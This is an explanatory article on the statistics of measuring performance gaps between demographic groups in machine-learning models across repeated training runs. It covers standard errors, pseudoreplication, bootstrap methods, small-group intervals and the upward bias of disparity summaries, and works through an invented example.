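# Testing performance gaps between demographic groups across repeated runs

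## The groups, the runs and the statistics used to compare them

Machine-learning models often perform better for some people than for others. A speech recogniser may mistranscribe Black speakers more often than white speakers, and a hospital risk score may miss a larger share of sick patients in one age band than in another. Researchers and auditors look for these differences by measuring performance separately for each demographic group. A group can be a single category, such as women or people over 65, or a combination of categories. The gap is the difference between two groups' scores on the same metric, usually in percentage points.

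Performance gaps between demographic groups vary from run to run. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same code and data produce a slightly different model each time, and its mistakes affect different people. Language models are also unstable because their answers depend on the wording of the question.

A team might train a model five times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run (one complete repetition of training or of evaluation), and find that one group scores three points lower on average than another. The team then has to decide whether the gap is real or whether five other seeds or a few hundred other test subjects would have closed it. Many published comparisons include little information that would help a reader decide this. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, note that speech-recognition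 research conventionally reports one trained system per configuration, and that any error bars cover only the choice of test recordings.

### Metrics and their denominators

Accuracy is the share of a group's members whom the model classifies correctly, and it treats all mistakes alike. Where the model gives a yes-or-no answer, such as flagging a patient as high-risk, other rates separate the mistakes by kind. Angelina Wang, in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, last updated in May 2026, writes the selection rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate as fractions. With accuracy added, they are:

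| Metric for one group | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | members the model classifies correctly | all members |
| Selection rate | members the model flags | all members |
| True positive rate | flagged members who have the condition | members who have the condition |
| False positive rate | flagged members who do not have it | members who do not have it |

Accuracy, the false positive rate and the true positive rate have different denominators. In a group of 50 people, 6 of them ill, accuracy is calculated over all 50, the false positive rate over the 44 who are not ill and the true positive rate over the 6 who are. If the model misses one more ill person, accuracy drops by 2 points and the true positive rate by nearly 17. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), who tried out their audit procedure *KAISEN* on synthetic patient records, therefore take the number of positive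 cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size for comparing true positive rates. A report that gives only the group's total size overstates how much data the true positive rate is based on.

Equal accuracy can also hide unequal treatment, since a model may miss sick patients in one group and raise false alarms in another at the same overall rate. Which error matters more depends on how the score is used. For hospital readmission, Roy and colleagues prioritize the missed-case rate (one minus the true positive rate), because a missed patient goes home without follow-up care, whereas a false alarm leads to some extra nursing visits. When a score predicts death in intensive care, a false alarm can prompt a premature conversation with the family about the aims of treatment, so a higher false positive rate in one group is itself a harm.

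### An invented data set

In this made-up example, a fixed test set has 1,000 people in group A, 100 in group B and 50 in group C. A team trains the same model five times, using seeds 1 to 5, and measures accuracy for each group after each run.

| Seed | A (1,000 people) | B (100 people) | C (50 people) | Gap A − B, points | Gap A − C, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
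| 2 | 0.904 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.902 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Group A scores higher than both other groups in every run. Group C's score varies most in percentage terms, although its best and worst runs differ by only three people (45 correct answers against 42). Group A's best and worst runs differ by eight people, which is less than one percentage point.

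### Spread, precision and the t statistic

The variance measures how far a set of numbers scatters around its mean. Group B's five accuracies lie 0, +1, −2, +2 and −1 points from their mean of 87%. The squares of these deviations add up to 10, and dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 2.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.6 points, and unlike the variance it is in the same units as the data.

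A standard deviation describes how much individual values vary, while the standard error of an estimate made from them is the standard deviation that estimate would show over many hypothetical repetitions of the study. For the mean of independent values, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose fasting blood sugar averages 106 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the standard error of the mean is 30/√36, or 5 mg/dL. Measuring more people would reduce the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same. Habibzadeh adds that many authors report the standard error because it is always smaller and makes their data look less variable.

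For group B, the same calculation gives a standard error of 1.6/√5, or about 0.7 points. This applies to retraining the model and scoring it on the same 100 people. A repetition with 100 new people would have a different standard error. The right one for a study depends on its unit of replication, the thing whose independent repetitions count as the sample size.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval is commonly the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, or more than two when the sample is small. Angelina Wang works through an audit in which a system selects 12 of 40 people in one group (30%) and 80 of 200 in another (40%). The gap is −10 percentage points and its standard error is about 8 points, so the 95% interval is −26 to +6. These data are compatible with no gap and with a very large one. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in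 *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value across many valid studies, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is nearly always that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. Textbook definitions tend to omit the other assumptions, but Greenland and colleagues insist on including them. A small p-value may mean that the gap is not zero, but it may equally mean that the analyst counted dependent observations as independent, or ran several analyses and reported the most striking.

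People commonly misread p-values in two ways. Some take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which it cannot be, because the calculation assumes that hypothesis. Others take a small p-value to mean a large effect. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), writing on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, point out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. Training does not seem to prevent either mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every population, including statisticians and teachers of methodology.

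Many researchers fix a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and call a result significant if the p-value falls below it. A false positive is a significant result when the true gap is zero, and the cut-off limits how often this happens in the long run, provided the test's assumptions hold. Power is the probability that the test comes out significant when a true gap of some stated size exists. It increases with sample size and decreases with noise in the scores. When power is low, a non-significant result gives almost no information about whether a gap exists.

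The t statistic is the gap divided by the standard error of the gap. In the selection audit it is −10/8, or about −1.25. Turning t into a p-value takes some care when there are few observations, and five is a common number of training runs. *Significance, P values and t-tests* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2013) compares five measurements of a protein, with a mean of 10.85 and a standard deviation of 0.96, with a reference value of 10. The standard error is 0.43 and t is 1.98. The normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off. Student's t distribution gives 0.119, because it allows for the fact that a standard deviation calculated from five values underestimates the true one more often than not.

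### Where the variation comes from

A score depends on which people or items are in the test set, so another sample from the same population would give a different score even if the model never changed. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. The number correct would still have a standard deviation of about 5 across fresh draws of 100 questions, so a lead of two is unremarkable. This variation is called sampling variance, and rerunning the models on the same questions will never reveal it.

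Developers split their records at random into training and test data, start the network from random initial weights, and feed it the training examples in random order. Some also randomly switch off parts of the network during training (dropout) or generate altered copies of the examples (augmentation). Training variance is how much a score changes from one random seed to the next when the test set is held fixed.

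How much each choice contributes depends on what is measured. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the data changed overall performance most. The initial weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, and the order of the examples and the search for good training settings each contributed about as much as the initial weights. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead measured gaps between groups, with the data split held fixed. They trained 50 models in each of three conditions. The gap varied little when only the initial weights changed, but when only the order of the examples changed, it varied about as much as when both did. The two results are compatible, since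 overall accuracy can hold steady while errors shift from one group to another. But the networks in the second study had a single hidden layer of 64 units, so the same ranking may not hold for a large language model.

A finished model's decisions can still change with the hardware and the numerical precision. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept models, records and thresholds fixed and varied only how the computer ran them. Under strict 32-bit arithmetic, none of one language model's 204,204 decisions differed from the 64-bit reference, while a less precise rounding mode flipped about 40. A compressed 8-bit configuration of a larger model had a much bigger effect. On an employment task, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap in selection rates between the sexes shrank from 5.7 to 4.2 points, bringing it within the audit's 5-point tolerance. Arithmetic is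 therefore usually a small source of variation, but an audit of one configuration may not hold for another.

**The wording of the prompt.** Each wording, name or template is one prompt draw from the many that someone could have used. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark problems without changing the correct answers and ran the models without random sampling. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wordings. Its score fell to 38.2% when a problem counted as solved only if the model got every version right, and rose to 99.2% when one correct version was enough. These extremes show that a score depends on the wording used, but they do not show how far it moves from one ordinary wording to the next, because the gap between them widens with more rewordings (the study used about 20 per problem on average).

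**Sampled answers.** Language models usually draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a right answer and then a wrong one. Sida Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from the noise of drawing the questions:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Averaging many answers to each question reduces the second term and leaves the first as it was.

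Training variance and sampling variance can differ greatly in size. Ginjala and colleagues measured both by adapting a speech model with six different seeds and scoring each version on the same recordings. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the word error rate spanned 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of recordings, was 1.76 points wide. In a second test, on accents, they enlarged the evaluation set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The interval around the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation of that ratio across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

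## Deciding what the repeated runs can tell you

Training variance and sampling variance bear on different claims about a gap, so an analyst has to settle the claim before choosing a test.

Someone who reports a gap between two groups may mean that one trained model has it, that the training method produces it on this test set, or that the method produces it for people in general. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) distinguishes a system, which will be used exactly as trained, from a method, which other people will run again. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) likewise separates a model "artifact" from the procedure that produced it. A hospital that buys a finished risk score needs to know about the system, because it will never use the models that other seeds would have produced. A team that proposes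 a fairer way of training is making a claim about a method.

The unit of replication depends on the claim. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends finding the level at which a repetition would draw new experimental conditions, such as the seed, the device or the user. For gaps between groups, the unit is usually the run, the person or both.

| Claim about the gap | What stays fixed | What a repetition would redraw | Unit of replication |
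|---|---|---|---|
| This trained model has it | the model | the people | person |
| The method produces it on this test set | the people | the seeds | run |
| The method produces it for people in general | the method | the seeds and the people | run and person |

If the claim covers one trained model and only the people in the test set, no statistical test is needed, because you can find the gap by counting the model's mistakes in each group.

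### One gap, two standard errors

In the invented data set, group A's average accuracy is 3.0 points higher than group B's. Take first the claim about the training method on this test set. Every run scores both groups, so each run gives one gap: 3.0, 2.4, 4.8, 1.2 and 3.6 points. Their standard deviation is 1.34 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.6. The t statistic is 3.0/0.6, or 5.0, and with five runs the p-value is about 0.0075. (This is a paired t-test; the alternatives come later.)

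For the claim about people, the relevant uncertainty is which people happened to be in the test set. The squared standard error of a share p among n people is p(1 − p)/n. Groups A and B contain different people, so their squared standard errors add:

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) = √0.001221 ≈ 0.035

The standard error is now 3.5 points, almost six times as large. Dividing the gap by it gives 0.86, for a p-value of about 0.39. This is the ordinary calculation for the model from seed 1, whose accuracies happen to equal the five-run averages. It is only an approximation for the average of the five models, where it makes the standard error slightly too large because the models do not all make mistakes on the same people.

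| | Over seeds | Over people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 5 runs, points | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Gap divided by standard error | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| p-value | 0.0075 | 0.39 |
| 95% interval, points | 1.3 to 4.7 | −4 to +10 |
| Standard error with 50 runs and the same spread, points | 0.19 | 3.5 |
| Gap divided by standard error with 50 runs | 16 | 0.86 |

Both calculations are correct. If the team trains a sixth model, it can expect group A to come out ahead again on these 1,100 people. But the data provide little evidence about whether the models would also be less accurate on another 100 people from group B. The average model makes 13 mistakes among the 100 people in group B, three more than the 10 it would make at group A's accuracy.

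Extra seeds do not help with this, because every run scores the same 100 people. Fifty runs raise t to about 16, but the standard error that combines training variance and people-level variance only falls from 3.54 points with five runs to 3.50 with fifty.

### Counting the same people five times

Five runs on the 1,100 people in groups A and B produce 5,500 decisions but add no new people to the test set. Treating the decisions as 5,000 separate observations from group A and 500 from group B wrongly lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 1.6, and the p-value from 0.39 to 0.055. With the same accuracies, a sixth run would lower the p-value to about 0.035, and ten runs in total would lower it to 0.007.

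This is pseudoreplication, the error of counting dependent observations as independent. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and calculates a tiny standard error from n = 1,000,000. The packets share one seed and one set of conditions, so the student has one experimental unit, observed a million times. The usual remedy is to reduce each independent unit to one number before doing any statistics. That number is the gap in each run for a claim about the training method, or the share of runs in which the model got each person right for a claim about people.

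Biologists have known about pseudoreplication for decades, but it still occurs in their studies. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to be sure. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (2018) found that among animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring, only 22% had genuine replication and 46% had pseudoreplication.

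Repeated measurements are easy to collect in machine-learning experiments, and there are many ways to mistake them for independent ones. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), a test that treated 64 overlapping subsamples as independent gave p-values far below 0.05, and the paper relies on effect sizes instead. In the ten-class experiments in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) saw classification performance rise steadily with the setting under study, but the rise was not distinguishable from noise once the analysis accounted for results that shared a seed.

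*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by averaging over the saved copies of a model within each phase of training and then comparing seeds. It also points out that 200 evaluation questions do not amount to 200 independent training seeds. Similarly, 200 seeds cannot substitute for a sample of 200 people.

Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tests group differences by resampling patients and reports how many models in a panel show a significant one. The paper cautions that this number is not a count of independent replications, because the models share their test patients and several share an image encoder. In the invented data, group A does better than group B in all five runs, but as evidence about people, those five results are close to a single result.

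### Splitting the variance

Sida Wang's split into data variance and prediction variance is an instance of the law of total variance, a standard identity in probability. With people in place of questions, it shows why the runs and the people have to stay separate:

total variance = variance between people of their average result + average over people of the variance between runs

Suppose that in group B, 80 people get a correct result from every model the method can produce, 6 get one from none of the models, and 14 get one from half of them. The average accuracy is 87%, as in the data. The correctness of a single decision about a randomly chosen person has a variance of 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.113. Of this, 0.078 comes from differences between people and 0.035 from the 14 people whose results change between runs.

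Averaging over more runs shrinks the variance between runs (0.035) toward zero but leaves the variance between people (0.078) unchanged. If the 14 people's results change independently of one another, the standard error for a sample of 100 people is 3.4 points with one run and levels off at 2.8 points as runs are added. Reducing it further requires a larger sample of people.

The decomposition does not show how much the group's score will move when the team retrains the model, because the two variances per person are the same whether the 14 results change independently or together. If they change independently, the standard deviation across runs is 1.9 points, close to the 1.6 in the data. If they all change together, so that a seed gets either all 14 right or all 14 wrong, accuracy is either 80% or 94% and the standard deviation is 7 points. Wang notes that one can calculate the spread of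 repeated scores from the question-level variances when the model samples each answer separately, but not when the randomness comes from a training seed, which can shift many answers at once. The team therefore has to estimate training variance by comparing whole runs.

Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, using the benchmark questions to test whether each pair's performance differed. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of pairs should have differed at the 0.05 level. More than 5% did on one benchmark, and fewer than 5% did on another, HellaSwag. An analyst has to measure both the variation between seeds and the variation between items.

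Consistency over repeated tests is a poor substitute for either. In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a coding model started from the same point and were tested on the same 500 software tasks at successive stages of training. One version was ahead at every stage, but when Wang redrew the tasks separately for each version, the trailing version often came out ahead. Comparing the two task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five consecutive stages raised it to 3.5.

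Much of that gain came from matching, since the two versions attempted the same tasks and a hard task lowered both scores. Groups A and B have no people in common, so comparing them cannot cancel out the difficulty of individual cases.

### What a shared test set hides

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write down a model with both levels. They designed it for comparing two training methods and deciding whether these are practically equivalent, but the variance formulas also clarify what happens with groups. The score of one run is

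score = long-run average of the method + seed effect + noise from the test items

The seed effect has variance σ², and the noise from the items has average variance v.

In their first setting, every run gets its own fresh test set. The variance of one score is then σ² + v, and the variance of the average of n runs is (σ² + v)/n. The spread between runs includes both kinds of variation, so a seed-level test also accounts for variation from the items. Suppose the team in the invented example had tested each of its five models on a new sample of 1,000 people from group A and 100 from group B, which would have required five times as many people. The standard deviation of the five gaps would be at least about 3.5 points instead of 1.3, and an average gap of 3.0 would typically give a t below 2.

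In the second setting, which nearly everyone uses, all runs share one test set. The spread between runs then measures only how much the score varies on those particular items. Knopov and Shvai call the difference on the given test set conditional, and the difference over the whole population of items unconditional. More runs bring the estimate closer to the conditional difference, which in the invented data is the gap the method produces on these 1,100 people.

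When two methods share a test set that is unusually hard for both, both scores fall equally and the difference between them doesn't change. Knopov and Shvai show that if the set happens to be harder for one method than for the other, the conditional difference shifts away from the unconditional one. They also show that this shift does not shrink as the number of runs grows and does not show up in the spread between runs.

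With demographic groups the problem is there from the start, because each group has its own sample:

gap on this test set = gap in the population + luck of group A's sample − luck of group B's sample

Luck here means how much better the method does, averaged over seeds, on the sampled people than on the whole group. Suppose the gap in the population is zero, but group B's sample of 100 contains three more people whom every model gets wrong than a typical sample would. Every run's gap is then three points too wide. The five gaps are still 3.0, 2.4, 4.8, 1.2 and 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.34 and a t of 5.0. Adding the same amount to every gap does not change their spread, so no analysis of the five gaps alone could detect the problem.

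The hidden part can be large in real models. Knopov and Shvai analyzed the 25 versions of the language model BERT that Sellam and colleagues trained from different seeds. On SST-2, a test of whether models recognize positive and negative sentences, the variance due to the choice of items was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. All 25 models classified the same 82% of the sentences correctly, so their scores hardly differed, but another set of sentences could have moved all the scores together. On RTE, a small test of logical inference with 277 items, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across runs, and the variance due to items was only about a fifth of the variance between runs. Group B in the invented data resembles SST-2, because its variance due to items is about 4.5 times its variance between runs.

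An analyst can use the individual results from a single test set to estimate the uncertainty that comes from sampling people, provided that those people are a random sample from the population of interest. If all the patients came from one hospital, resampling them gives no information about patients elsewhere. Knopov and Shvai say that drawing conclusions about a different population requires either several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise.

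### Resampling both runs and people

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed data and recalculating the result each time. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues does this for seeds and test items at once. It requires a table that records, for every run and every person, whether the model was right. For the gap between groups A and B, the steps are:

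1. Draw five runs at random from the five, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 people from group A and, separately, 100 from group B, again with replacement.
3. Calculate the gap in each of the drawn runs, using the same drawn people every time, and average the five gaps.
4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting averages as a 95% interval.

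Each model scores both groups, so both groups use the same drawn runs. The effect of a seed that lowers accuracy for everyone then largely cancels out of the gap. The groups do not overlap, so each needs its own draw of people. In the invented example, the standard error would be roughly the people-level 3.5 points, because people account for nearly all the variance.

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias. Their models had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, and the bias score measured how closely the models' treatment of 60 occupations followed the real share of women in them. One remedy is to train on extra sentences with the pronouns swapped. The team compared adding these sentences at the end of training with using them from the beginning. Using them from the beginning lowered the bias score by a further 0.064, with these p-values:

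| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

A team that looked only at variation across seeds would have reported a clear improvement. The bootstrap for the bias score resamples the 60 occupations rather than the 720 test sentences, because the score compares occupations.

The two-way bootstrap also has weaknesses when there are few runs. Knopov and Shvai simulated experiments on a shared test set and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference. When seed effects were large, intervals from resampling only the items contained it about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Two-way bootstrap intervals contained it 84% of the time with two runs and 94% to 95% with five to eight. Resampling only a few values understates their variance, by half with two runs and by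 a fifth with five. When seed effects were small, the two-way intervals were too wide and contained the true difference 98% to 100% of the time.

Some studies report the two levels without combining them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) resamples 1,000 test documents within each of five seeds. For each legal article, it then counts how many of the five intervals for the change in a fairness gap include zero. For ethnicity, no article's intervals consistently excluded zero across the seeds. The count is easy to read and guards against conclusions that depend on one lucky seed. But the five intervals use the same documents, so all five could exclude zero because of one unusual sample.

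Ferrer and colleagues suggest resampling the test data separately for each seed and pooling all the scores into one interval. Because this pools the runs instead of averaging them, the interval does not keep narrowing as the team adds seeds. It describes roughly where one newly trained model might score, which is useful to someone about to train a single model. The Multi-Bootstrap instead describes the average over models.

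### Twenty runs with one result

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme case of repetition that adds no evidence about a gap. They studied a system that predicts which students at a Canadian college will complete their program, and tried six ways of adjusting its predictions to make them fairer. One of the six uses a small auxiliary model with a random element, so they reran that adjustment with 20 seeds. For gender and residency, every group's metrics were identical in all 20 runs.

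The seed affected only the auxiliary model, while the main prediction model and the 42,138 test students stayed the same. For gender, the adjustment changed no predictions in any run. For residency, it changed 706 predictions in every run, all of them for international students.

Among students who went on to succeed, the system correctly predicted success for 96.6% of women and 93.1% of men. This gap of 3.5 percentage points was the same in all 20 runs, so its standard deviation across seeds is zero and a t-test over seeds would divide by zero. Taken literally, the gap is infinitely significant, but so is any nonzero gap that is identical in every run, even one caused by a single student.

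A rate can be identical in every run and still be very uncertain, as it was for the smallest group. The test set contained 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students and missing data. Their true positive rate was 66.7% in every run, and the published rates imply that this was 12 of 18 successful students. When McConvey and colleagues resampled the students, the 95% interval ran from 44% to 88%. They had run the 20 seeds to check that their results did not depend on a particular random start, and the seeds work for that purpose. But they can't show whether the gap would be the same for other students, or even whether the main model would still have it after retraining.

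Before testing across seeds, an analyst should find out which random choices the seed controls and whether any predictions change. A standard deviation near zero may mean that the method is stable, or that the seed was not used in the relevant part of the system.

### When the run is the right unit

Developers often want to know whether a training method reliably produces a gap on a benchmark, or whether a new method reliably reduces it. The seed-level test is the right one for these questions. Knopov and Shvai argue that benchmark comparisons are usually about the difference on the given test set. In the invented example, a t of 5.0 is good evidence that the gap on these 1,100 people does not depend on one unlucky seed, and the team could reasonably use the same test set to look for the gap's cause.

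Resampling people would be the wrong choice here, because a single model can differ greatly from others trained the same way. Among the 25 BERT models of Sellam and colleagues, overall accuracy on the pronoun task barely changed with the seed, but the gender-bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported a score anywhere in that range. Testing it on more sentences would have measured that model's bias more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how much bias varies between seeds.

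A run also has to repeat every random stage that the claim covers. Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each BERT model, and their method averages the five before comparing seeds, because classifiers built on the same BERT model are not independent. Many teams download one pretrained model and repeat only the final stage of training. Knopov and Shvai point out that such a comparison estimates only how the method behaves when it starts from that one model.

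The same issue applies to the training data. Most teams keep them fixed while changing the seed, so their runs can't show how the results would differ with other data. Ferrer and colleagues accept this as long as the claim mentions the specific training set. Researchers who want a claim that extends beyond one training set can resample the training data too, which requires training a new model each time. For the invented data, the five runs support this claim: "With this training set, the method produces models that are on average 3.0 points less accurate for the 100 people tested in group B than for the 1,000 tested in group A (95% interval over seeds, 1.3 to 4.7)."

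## How small groups inflate variance and apparent gaps

Most of the uncertainty about whether groups A and B differ beyond the people tested comes from group B, which has only 100 people. Small groups also push many summaries of disparity upward, so a model with no true gaps appears to have them.

### The standard error of a rate and of a gap

Suppose a model has probability p of being right about a randomly chosen member of a group. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, so that the average is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance for one person is therefore

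p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent values add, so the number of right answers among n people has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a rate divides its variance by n², which gives

standard error of a rate = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If two groups have no members in common, their squared standard errors add:

standard error of a gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

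This calculation gives the 3.5 points for groups A and B. Group A contributes 0.9 squared percentage points to the sampling variance and group B contributes 11.3, about 93% of the total, so enlarging group A would barely reduce the variance.

| People in A | People in B | Standard error of the gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.8 |

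If 12 of the 100 people in group B were ill and the model flagged 9 of them, n would be 12 and the standard error of the true positive rate would be 12.5 points.

The formula also assumes that each observation comes from a different person. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) covers the case where each person supplies several texts. With m texts per person, the variance grows by a factor of roughly 1 + ρ(m − 1), where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between people. For example, if ten speakers supply 30 recordings each and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 3.9, so the 300 recordings provide about as much information as 77 independent ones.

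### Intervals for small groups

The simple 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, assumes a normal distribution and calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Both shortcuts fail when n is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that if every answer is right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even if the sample contains only three questions.

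The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate rather than from the observed rate. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. For example, six right answers out of six do not rule out a true rate of 70%, because that rate implies a large standard error. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is wider than necessary.

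| Result | Simple normal interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, 87 of 100 right | 80% to 94% | 79% to 92% | 79% to 93% |
| Group C, 44 of 50 right | 79% to 97% | 76% to 94% | 76% to 95% |
| 6 of 6 ill people flagged | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 54% to 100% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for group B, but it changes the conclusion for the group of six. In Anglin's simulations with high true rates and fewer than 50 observations, simple 95% intervals often contained the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Bowyer and colleagues found that coverage was still only 92.5% with 100 questions. Both papers recommend the Wilson interval. Anglin slightly prefers a simplified version, Agresti-Coull, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the simple formula.

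Resampling people does not solve the problem. If all six answers are right, every bootstrap sample will also have six right answers. To correct for this, Anglin adds one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling, which brought coverage to 95% or more in all the simulated conditions for single rates.

Newcombe's hybrid score method calculates an interval for a gap by combining the two groups' Wilson intervals. In the invented data, it gives −2.6 to +11.2 points for the gap between A and B, while the simple formula gives −3.8 to +9.8. The Newcombe interval extends further above the observed gap of 3.0 points than below it because an observed accuracy of 87% leaves more room for the true value to be lower than higher.

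### Why the largest gap is too large

Auditors who compare several groups often report the difference between the best-served and the worst-served group. Suppose five groups of 100 people all have a true accuracy of 0.90, so each observed accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Some groups will score higher than others by chance, and the reported difference is between the highest and lowest scores. If we treat the observed accuracies as normally distributed, this difference averages about 7 points with five groups and about 9 with ten.

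| People in each group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 points | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

In the invented data, the model from seed 1 has accuracies of 90%, 87% and 88% on the three groups, so its largest gap is 3 points. Even if every group had a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone would produce a largest gap of about 5 points on average with test sets of these sizes.

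Combining attributes creates more groups with fewer people in each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Even a large test set has few or no people in many of these groups.

The upward bias also makes an ordinary t-test of absolute gaps against zero invalid. The test assumes that the estimates average zero when there is no true gap, but absolute gaps are never negative, so noise alone makes their average positive. Suppose five runs produce gaps of +1, −1, +2, −2 and 0 points. Their mean is zero, and so is t. With absolute values, the mean is 1.2 points, t is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.03. Fifty runs with the same pattern would raise t to about 11, even though the two groups perform equally well on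 average.

The analyst can still use a t-test if they keep the sign of the gap and decide beforehand which group to subtract from which. Picking the worst-looking group after seeing the results and then testing it reintroduces the bias and requires the corrections used when comparing three or more groups.

### Lum, Zhang and Bower's correction

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of condensing many groups' scores into one number and found that, in simulations, all six overstated the true disparity. The six measures included the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest scores, the average distance from the mean, and the variance across groups. Software for fairness audits offers several of these, and Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit uses the highest and lowest scores.

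For the variance, the overstatement has an exact formula. Each observed score is a true score plus sampling error, so

expected variance of the observed scores = variance of the true scores + average squared standard error

The last term is zero only if there is no sampling error. It also differs between attributes, which distorts comparisons between them. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the disparity was more overstated when the groups were smaller and more numerous. An auditor who measures disparity across 40 languages and across 15 age bands would therefore tend to find more disparity by language, even if the true disparities were identical.

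The main simulation had 100 groups and about 5,000 people. The groups either had 50 members each or ranged from 10 to 90 members. Their true accuracy was either 0.80 in every group or spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.90. When every group has 50 members and a true accuracy of 0.80, the average squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. The observed group scores then have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, even though the true standard deviation is zero.

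The natural correction subtracts the average of the groups' estimated squared standard errors from the observed variance and replaces any negative result with zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the estimates centered on the true variance before negative values were replaced with zero.

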